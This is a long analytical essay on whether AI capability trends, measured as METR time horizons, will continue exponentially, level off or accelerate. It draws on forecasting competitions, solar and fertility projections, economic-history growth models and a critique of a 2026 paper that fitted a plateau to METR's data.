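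### Damped trends

The best general evidence against simply continuing a trend comes from forecasting competitions, in which researchers run many methods on the same large collection of series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, used 1,001 series from one of these, including company sales, macroeconomic figures and population data. Methods that continued a straight line had tended to overshoot at long distances. Gardner and McKenzie added a damping factor, φ, to one such method. If S is the current level and T is the current rise per period, the forecast τ periods ahead is

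S + T · (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

The forecast is a straight line when φ is 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, each rise is smaller than the last and the forecast levels off at S + T·φ/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, all future rises add up to nine times the current one. The method fits φ to the past values of each series.

Damping reduced the average error only slightly for forecasts one period ahead, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but reduced it from 24.8% to 21.7% for forecasts eighteen periods ahead. The median error improved less, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that applying a damped trend to every series was still difficult to beat.

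If the AI time horizon measured by METR keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow by a factor of about 380 over five years. Damping the trend on the logarithmic scale, with φ = 0.9 per year, would reduce that factor to about 80.

But the 1985 study is weak evidence for damping METR's line. Most of the gain came from quarterly and monthly series with erratic trends. In a subset of 111 series that the study examined more closely, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The method damped only about a fifth of these and was about as accurate on them as the straight line. Forecasts from a rival method that damped every trend fell well below the data when the trend was strong. METR's line resembles a strong yearly trend much more than a noisy monthly sales figure. Damping is a sensible precaution when a trend is hard to tell from noise, but that isn't the main worry with a series that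 has doubled ten times.

### Solar power, fertility and air speed

Forecasters who expect a trend to level off have a poor record in some well-known cases. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios for how much solar capacity the world will install. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart of these scenarios by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, but its main scenario still showed installations staying at about that level. In 2018 the scenario had them declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The scenario assumed governments would do only what they had already announced, so it wasn't strictly a prediction, but many people read it as one.

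Solar installations kept rising until 2025, when they reached 634 gigawatts by the IEA's count. The IEA now expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, a fall of 14% and the first in more than a decade, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The main cause is China, which now makes solar producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. Growth had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Even so, in August the analysis firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 gigawatts for 2026, which it has since cut to 556.

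The IEA wrongly predicted for years that annual solar installations would level off, but people who extended the curve were also wrong. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar still supplies only a few per cent, so it will fall far short of that. The cost of solar power has kept falling. Whether the solar trend has ended depends on whether the term refers to cost or to annual installations.

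Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a similar example from demography. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline was about to level off, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may finally have stopped falling, many years after the first projections said it would. The essay compares these projections and the solar scenarios to a forecast from early 2026 that AI's time horizons would level off, which the next model soon contradicted. It accepts that every such trend must end eventually, but criticizes forecasters for repeatedly predicting that the end is about to come.

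The same essay describes a trend that did stop, the air speed record. It rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for a better one. The AI Impacts data contain little warning of this. Until 1956 the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year. A British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, then broke it by a wide margin, and the average rate rose to 129 miles per hour a year. The last record in the data was set in 1976 and has stood for half a century. If the record had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would now be around 14,000 km/h.

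A forecaster in the 1960s who extrapolated from sixty years of progress and a recent acceleration would have been badly wrong. To do better, they would have needed to know about engines and what governments would pay for. Solar installations also fell for a reason that could be found in Chinese electricity policy but not in the installation data. Writers picked these few cases because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions of a plateau fail.

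### Which technologies have long records

The systematic studies also have a selection bias, because databases of long records contain too many technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on both its cost and its production. People rarely publish decades of figures on a product that stalled early and disappeared.

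Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year on the log scale. They disclosed this choice, and it makes sense in a study of improving technologies. But they judged improvement over the whole record, including the years that the test was supposed to forecast, so somebody forecasting at an early date wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. For example, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

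The technologies in the database had improved quickly, and to be included in the study they also had to keep improving, at least on average, until their records ended. AI has met only the first condition, since people graph its progress because it has improved quickly so far. The error formula therefore probably understates the error in extrapolating a trend whose later years are still unknown. A forecaster who relies on it should allow for a greater chance of a stall than the formula does, although the studies don't show how much greater.

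## Does economic history contain earlier cases of accelerating growth?

Most of the technologies in these databases improved at a roughly steady rate, so they offer little evidence about whether growth can speed up. World economic output is the one long record in which it clearly did. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) puts gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. That is about 15 and a half doublings, or one every 780 years on average. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

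The figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated population of four million multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so output grew mostly because population did. Since then people have become richer and had fewer children, so output has grown faster than population. Roodman prefers output to population because it is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

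### Hanson's growth modes

In the debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson cited earlier accelerations of the world economy. His earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), models two million years of growth as a series of exponential modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode begins as a tiny part of the economy, has almost no effect on the total for a long time, and eventually outgrows the older mode.

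The simplest version adds the modes together. Hanson preferred one that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a equal to 1 this is ordinary addition. A smaller a makes the transition more gradual, and a larger one makes it more abrupt. The best fit had three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
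| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson also counted an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains did. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

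The narrow range makes this look much more precise than it is. World output has sped up only twice in the model, and the third ratio compares output with animal brains, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. In the version that adds the modes, industry doubles every 15 years. The fit then needs an extra mode before industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. The next doubling time in that version could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

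The timing is even less certain. The predicted date for the next mode is 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066 or one of several later years up to 2162, depending on the version of the model and what the modes are assumed to have in common. Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The version that simply adds the modes together predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth and dated the arrival of industry 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data.

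The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson's data allow for improvements in the quality of goods, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode in which output doubles in days.

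### Growth that feeds on itself

The other account has no separate modes. Growth speeds up continuously because a larger economy produces more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this from two assumptions. The first comes from Malthus: population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. If A is the level of technology, p the population and land is fixed, output is A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1, and income per person is A·p^(α−1). Holding that income constant means that

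growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Kremer's other assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so the growth rate of A is g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Together these give

growth rate of p = g·p / (1 − α)

The population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, and Kremer's figures broadly fit this pattern. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% a year from then to year 1, 0.073% a year from year 1 to 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s.

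Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice age ended, a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a growth curve. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been ahead when contact resumed around 1500. The Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The technology and land area rankings of the four inhabited regions would match by chance only one time in 24. This is decent support for the mechanism, although the regions differed in much more than size, and it can't establish how fast growth should accelerate.

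### Why the curve reaches infinity

Kremer's equation is a special case of

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as y does. Kremer's simple model has B equal to 1.

To solve the equation, put everything involving y on one side:

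y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from a starting value y₀ at time zero gives

(y₀^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = s·t

and therefore

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. Because it is raised to a negative power, y goes to infinity at that moment, which is

T = y₀^(−B) / (s·B) = 1 / (B·g₀)

where g₀ = s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start. This is hyperbolic growth, with the exponent k from the earlier formula equal to 1/B. An economy that grows by 4% a year and has a B of 0.5 would reach infinity in 50 years. Any B above zero gives a finite date, however small it is, though a smaller B puts the date further off.

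In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, its growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted to know whether random events would make infinite output possible rather than certain. His model adds a constant rate of depreciation and random shocks whose effects carry forward to the equation above. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to have ideas and so delays later growth. In simulations that start from the actual figure for 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one history and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

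Fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output should take about a third less time than the one before. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Even with the randomness in the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69.

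These numbers describe the model's behavior, and Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. In a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, he calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but adds that this doesn't count for much. An infinity usually means that the model leaves out something that starts to matter. For instance, new ideas take time to spread, and production uses up natural resources. When Roodman added resource depletion to a related model, output took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy may be less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests, and that it could either take off or collapse.

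Predicted dates for infinity also have a poor record:

| Curve | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | about 1960 | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbolic comparison, output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with another economist's output figures | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, output | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, output | 2019 | 2047 |

Three of these dates have passed. In Roodman's own series, 19 more years of data moved the date back by 16 years.

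### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data can't support these claims. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Both Kremer and Roodman rely heavily on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

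Errors in the early population estimates are large enough to change whether growth appears to accelerate. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth speeds up from 0.037% to 0.061% a year. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, or 50% higher, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034% a year. One published set of error margins for that year is plus or minus 75%. Roodman found that the median date moved by only three or four years if the early figures were all too high or all too low, but this check doesn't test the effect of an error in a single figure.

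Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well, and he finds it plausible because farming societies differed so much from industrial ones in their energy sources, transport, education and institutions. He also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

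In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but thought that removing them mostly returns us to what we believed beforehand. He argued that a series of three exponentials should fit better than Roodman's curve because it has more adjustable parameters, but that it fits poorly after 1500, where the data are most reliable, because growth kept rising for centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years needn't look like two exponentials added together, and that even the figures after 1500 are rough.

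Roodman's reply was mainly about method. Garfinkel had tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, but any B above zero leads to a singularity. More importantly, a claim that separate phases fit "at least as well" means little without an explicit model of the errors. If the errors can be anything, any curve can be said to fit world history, because every discrepancy can be called noise. A proper model includes assumptions about the errors, for example that they are independent of one another, so the data can show that the model is wrong.

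Roodman is right that this makes the comparison clearer, but his own model fails part of the test. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above what the model predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been well below the predictions, a pattern that independent errors would not produce. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, though he points out that Hanson's episodes lead to an explosion too. Rigorous methods also can't make up for bad data, and for the period before 1500 the reasonable position seems to be that nobody knows whether growth was accelerating.

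### The slowdown since the 1960s

The hyperbolic account fits the recent figures worst, and those figures are far more reliable than the older ones. With a B of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the formula for T implies that output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000.

Kremer's mechanism offers an explanation, because it needs extra output to lead to more people, who then have more ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of that loop to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer, and says that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Roodman is less sure that the acceleration has ended, because history contains other slowdowns and a pause of a century is short in a record of 12,000 years.

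Some economists doubt that even steady exponential growth is the right description. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. That yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found that additive growth fits the data better, even when the analysis is initially biased against it. This is the kind of explicit comparison that Roodman asked for, and it supports occasional step increases in the yearly amount. However, it compares additive growth with exponential growth, not hyperbolic growth, and productivity isn't the same as total output.

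### What a forecaster of AI can take from this

Economic history, whichever account of it is right, weakens the argument that a forecast of much faster growth from AI needs extraordinary evidence because growth has been steady for as long as anyone can remember. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes this point, but adds that the case for another acceleration is somewhat weaker if history consists of separate modes, since there is no strong reason to expect them to follow a pattern.

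The mechanism behind past accelerations in growth is more useful for thinking about AI than the curve fitted to them. If AI could do the work of human researchers, extra output could again fund extra researchers, which might restore the feedback loop that broke when birth rates fell. Whether that happens depends on what AI can do and on what else limits research, and we can't learn either from data on ancient populations. The historical models also can't be used to predict whether METR's trend line will bend upward in the next five years, because their own dates for an economic explosion are decades apart, and the value of B for AI can't be inferred from its value for the world economy. Some forecasters fit hyperbolic curves to AI data directly, and those fits have to be justified by the AI data alone.

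## Can the data distinguish exponential growth from growth that levels off?

Exponential growth always ends, but this changes a forecast only if someone can say roughly when. Other cases of exponential growth don't help much to predict the timing, so the obvious place to look is the AI data itself. If AI time horizons follow a logistic curve, new models should at some point start to fall below the exponential trend, but the shortfall only becomes visible very late.

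### How long the bend stays hidden

Let h be the current level of a logistic curve, K its ceiling, and E the level that the exponential it started from would have today. The logistic formula then simplifies to

1/h = 1/E + 1/K

Multiplying by h and rearranging gives

h/E = 1 − h/K

The curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

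| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling times since the 1% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 75% | 75% | 8.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.8 |

METR's figure for a single model can be off by about a factor of two. A logistic curve doesn't fall to half the exponential it initially follows until its inflection point, at half its ceiling. Growing from 1% of the ceiling to that point takes 6.6 of the exponential's doubling times, or nearly four years at METR's original rate of 212 days per doubling.

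Halfway is only a rule of thumb. Models share much of their measurement error, so several models in a row that score below the exponential could reveal the bend somewhat sooner. But nobody knows E, so forecasters have to estimate the exponential from the same data. Once the data begin to bend, the fitted line tilts down with them, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

Watching the growth rate doesn't help much either. A logistic curve grows at the rate r·(1 − h/K), where r is the initial growth rate, h is the current level and K is the ceiling. When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has therefore fallen by only a tenth. A doubling time that started at 212 days would then be 236 days, which is still inside METR's confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

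Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about a logistic curve's growth rate but almost none about its damping term, 1 − h/K, which slows growth as the level h approaches the ceiling K. With perfect measurements, three points would determine the curve. For example, a curve that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year and 3.96 after two must have a ceiling of 100. But measuring the last value about one per cent too low, as 3.92, gives a ceiling of 50, and measuring it about one per cent too high, as 4, gives no ceiling at all.

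METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the data would lead to "wildly different asymptotes". *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows this effect with artificial data. When the data included only early and middle measurements of a logistic process, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

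All this assumes that the true curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling and then slow. Before that point, forecasters couldn't work out the ceiling even with unlimited perfect data. Similarly, if the enthusiasts who buy a new technology first behave differently from everyone else, forecasters can't use those purchases to estimate how many other people will want it. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get a ceiling, but it will come from the choice of formula.

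Fitted S-curves also tend to put the inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, a year later, there had been at least ten times as many.

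### A plateau in METR's data?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025), adjusting the curve's ceiling, its steepness and the date of its inflection point. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

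They judged fit by the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the curve and the measured horizons. It was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The logistic curve's apparently clear advantage depends on measuring the errors in minutes. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats a 20% error as equally serious for every model. In minutes, a 20% error is 27 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, and less than half a second for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. Squaring the errors makes GPT-5's count about 17 million times as much as GPT-2's. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models and hardly at all on those from 2019 to 2023.

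A curve that levels off can fit recent models closely and still miss early ones by a large factor. The later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes. A curve that passes close to o3 and to GPT-5, from August, is at roughly two hours in early June. If that is the inflection point, the ceiling is about four hours. To also pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, the curve must have doubled about every two months in its early stages. Extended back to February 2019, it gives a horizon below a thousandth of a second, when GPT-2's measured horizon was two seconds. The error is enormous on a logarithmic scale but negligible when measured in minutes.

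Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon, for example, is much less than five minutes. The logarithms also show the doubling time getting shorter, which no single logistic curve can produce because its doubling time can only get longer. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 212 days in the original data since 2019.

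The comparison also favoured the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the same data they had used for fitting, and the logistic curve has one more adjustable number. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both are fitted by minimising the same error, the best logistic curve can never fit that data worse than the best exponential.

METR didn't fit its exponential to minimise that error. When an analyst refitted an exponential to METR's raw horizons instead of their logarithms, with data up to GPT-5, its squared error on the raw scale fell by a factor of twelve, which is about the gap between 340 and 27. The datasets differ slightly, so this doesn't prove that the whole gap is an artefact of the fitting method, but it suggests that much of it is. Ge and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the comparison "is not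 fair", for these reasons.

### What happened next

The logistic curve's ceiling can be compared with later models' horizons. The four-hour ceiling is an estimate, but the published error means it couldn't be higher than about five and a quarter hours. Even if the curve's entire error fell on GPT-5, the curve would pass within about 20 minutes of that model's horizon.

Ge and colleagues' data stop one model before Claude Opus 4.5. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. This result alone couldn't settle much, because its confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty.

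METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. After correcting a statistical mistake in March, METR put the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about three times the estimated ceiling.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure, because METR had switched to a new set of tasks in the meantime. The switch raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours, or eight at most. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is within that range, so a cautious reader in March 2026 could still have thought a plateau was possible.

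That soon became much harder to believe. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. AI progress may still level off, but it didn't do so at the height or on the date the logistic curve implied.

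METR's original trend was also too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, a horizon that doubles every seven months would have reached just over three hours a year later. The new tasks explain some of the gap between that figure and 12 hours, but probably not all of it. The result is therefore evidence against the plateau, but it doesn't show that the seven-month exponential was right.

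### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for expecting a plateau. They split AI capability into two parts, the base model and reasoning. Reasoning here means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula for the horizon is

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. The parts multiply because, in this account, reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better.

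On this account, base models improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then slowed because further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning arrived just in time to keep the overall trend going, and it will slow down too. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data and estimated that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast flattens after about July 2026. Until then it stays close to METR's exponential, so it also failed to predict how fast horizons would grow in early 2026.

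The squared errors from this exercise are a further reason to distrust the scoring. The two-part formula had an error of 204 with logistic parts and 2,875 with exponential parts, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But setting γ₂ to zero turns the exponential version into METR's plain exponential, whose error was 340. A more flexible formula shouldn't fit eight times worse than a special case of itself. This one did because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part formulas to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on a different measure.

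The paper also proves a theorem about what happens when several logistic technologies multiply. It takes k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, and spaces their inflection points evenly, a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates. The theorem describes three stages:

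| Stage | Behaviour of f | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before x = 0 | Proportional to e^(kx), to within a factor of five | About k |
| From x = 0 to x = kα | Roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²) | Falls steadily from k to 0 |
| After the last inflection point | Between 1/4 and 1 | Close to 0 |

In the first stage, all k technologies grow exponentially, so their growth rates add up to k. Each time one passes its inflection point, the total drops by about 1. After all k have passed theirs, little growth remains.

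The proof is sound, but the plateau follows almost directly from the assumptions. If a fixed number of quantities each have a ceiling, so does their product. The theorem also can't explain how one technology after another could keep a trend exponential, because the growth rate in its formula is highest at the start and only falls after that. Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the last inflection point, but growth at a steadily falling rate isn't exponential. The formula they fitted to the data avoids this problem, because reasoning contributes nothing before 2024 and then adds new growth.

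Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes no third technology will arrive when progress from reasoning slows. They say that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one. Their forecast of a plateau depends much more on that assumption than on METR's data.

### What the paper gets right

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They are right that such forecasts are fragile. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said it wasn't clear that progress would plateau.

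Kwa and colleagues at METR had said much the same. In their appendix on alternative curves, they write that, without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". This is a reason not to fit a logistic curve at all, and it applies to a distant inflection point as much as to a recent one. Ge and colleagues instead describe the METR researchers as claiming that a logistic fit puts the inflection point far in the future.

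However, other parts of the paper go well beyond fragility, saying that the data do not support exponential growth and concluding that the increase is "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has an even firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although its abstract still says that the aim is to show fragility. Data that can't distinguish exponential growth from growth that levels off can't rule out either one, so the evidence better supports the original title, which asked whether growth is exponential, than the new one, which says it isn't.

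A more careful comparison supports the modest version of the claim. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the results on METR's individual tasks: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that can bend upward, and an S-curve with a ceiling. It scores each shape by how well it predicts results left out of the fit, so a shape doesn't automatically score better for having an extra adjustable number. All four did about equally well, but the straight line reaches a one-month time horizon in 2028, while the S-curve almost never reaches it.

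Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis had used only recent models, and guessed that the full record since 2019 would favour a straight line or a slight upward bend. The analyst refitted all four shapes with the older models included, and they still predicted left-out results about equally well. One of the curves could have bent either way, and it bent upward, so the data showed no sign of a slowdown, though they couldn't rule out a ceiling well above the horizons reached so far. The test is also limited, because predicting a left-out result from a period the data already cover is much easier than predicting how next year's models will perform.

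### "All exponentials become S-curves"

Ge and colleagues' curve was the forecast from early 2026 that Scott Alexander compared, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, to the failed projections for solar power and birth rates. He gave the curve first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

This is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, because they presented the curve as one possibility and the essay treats it as a prediction. But Alexander's point that a trend needn't end just when somebody analyses it is a good answer to people who treat "all exponentials become S-curves" as a forecast. Growth must end somewhere whether a series is at 1% of its ceiling or at 50%, so knowing that it must end doesn't help anyone tell how close AI is to its ceiling.

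Alexander also argues that people who say AI will never reach some worrying level need to justify that claim. If they have a model of what drives progress, they should be able to say how fast data centres and algorithms will improve, and where existing models of this kind go wrong. If they have no such model, Alexander thinks they should by default expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. That default needs its own defence, but asking for a model is reasonable.

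Other people who build or criticise forecasts disagree about whether to use a model that everyone knows will eventually be wrong. Critics of exponentials say that a curve with no end is incomplete, and that forecasters should at least estimate a range for the ceiling, even if the estimate is poor. They add that a forecast that leaves out the ceiling will still be wrong when growth levels off, just as an investor who never considers a market crash still loses money when one happens.

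Defenders of exponential extrapolation reply that every useful model leaves something out. Someone calculating where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant, although it weakens with height, because the difference is too small to matter. Similarly, an exponential can describe the next year or two well without being a forecast for the next fifty. Defenders also argue that a guessed S-curve may be worse than a model with no ceiling. People who draw one tend to put the present at the midpoint, which implies a ceiling of twice the current level. If the series is really at 1% of its ceiling, that guess is fifty times too low.

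One of the people who used the baseball comparison noticed a weakness in it. A ball comes back down to where constant gravity is a good approximation, whereas exponential growth quickly leaves the range in which an exponential model is a good approximation. If the ceiling on time horizons is a thousand times the current level, it is only ten doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, the exponential would reach the ceiling in 3.6 years, when the logistic curve would be at half the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the current level, this would take 7.2 years.

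So each side is right for a different length of forecast. With a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's level, the logistic and exponential forecasts for next year differ by less than 1%, so adding the ceiling isn't worth the effort. The ceiling matters a great deal for a forecast ten years ahead, and even a very rough estimate of it would help, because an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date of the bend by less than four years.

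METR is among the more cautious users of its own trend. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, it projected an upper bound on performance only six months ahead, and only after checking that the trend seemed to be holding.

For longer forecasts, it is hard to find a ceiling to put in the model. The size of the population sets a limit on an epidemic that is known in advance, but time horizons have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon. Any ceiling therefore has to come from limits on what drives progress, such as money, electricity, data or research ideas. One sceptic has bet $250 that time horizons will grow much more slowly than an exponential. The sceptic listed specific reasons why AI progress should slow down and said that none of them came from fitting an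 S-curve.

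## Is AI progress faster than exponential, or did it change speed?

Time horizons in early 2026 were longer than METR's seven-month doubling time had implied. Forecasters have two main explanations. One is that growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The other is that there was a trend break, in which growth moved from one steady rate to a faster one. If there was a trend break, the best forecast is that the new doubling time will hold until something else changes.

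### From seven months to less than four

METR's doubling time depends on which models the line goes through and on which tasks they attempted. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, it fitted lines from three starting dates, using both the old and the new tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
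| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The original study, which ended in early 2025, found a doubling time of 212 days. By November 2026, METR's figure was about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year. That is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so they aren't evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

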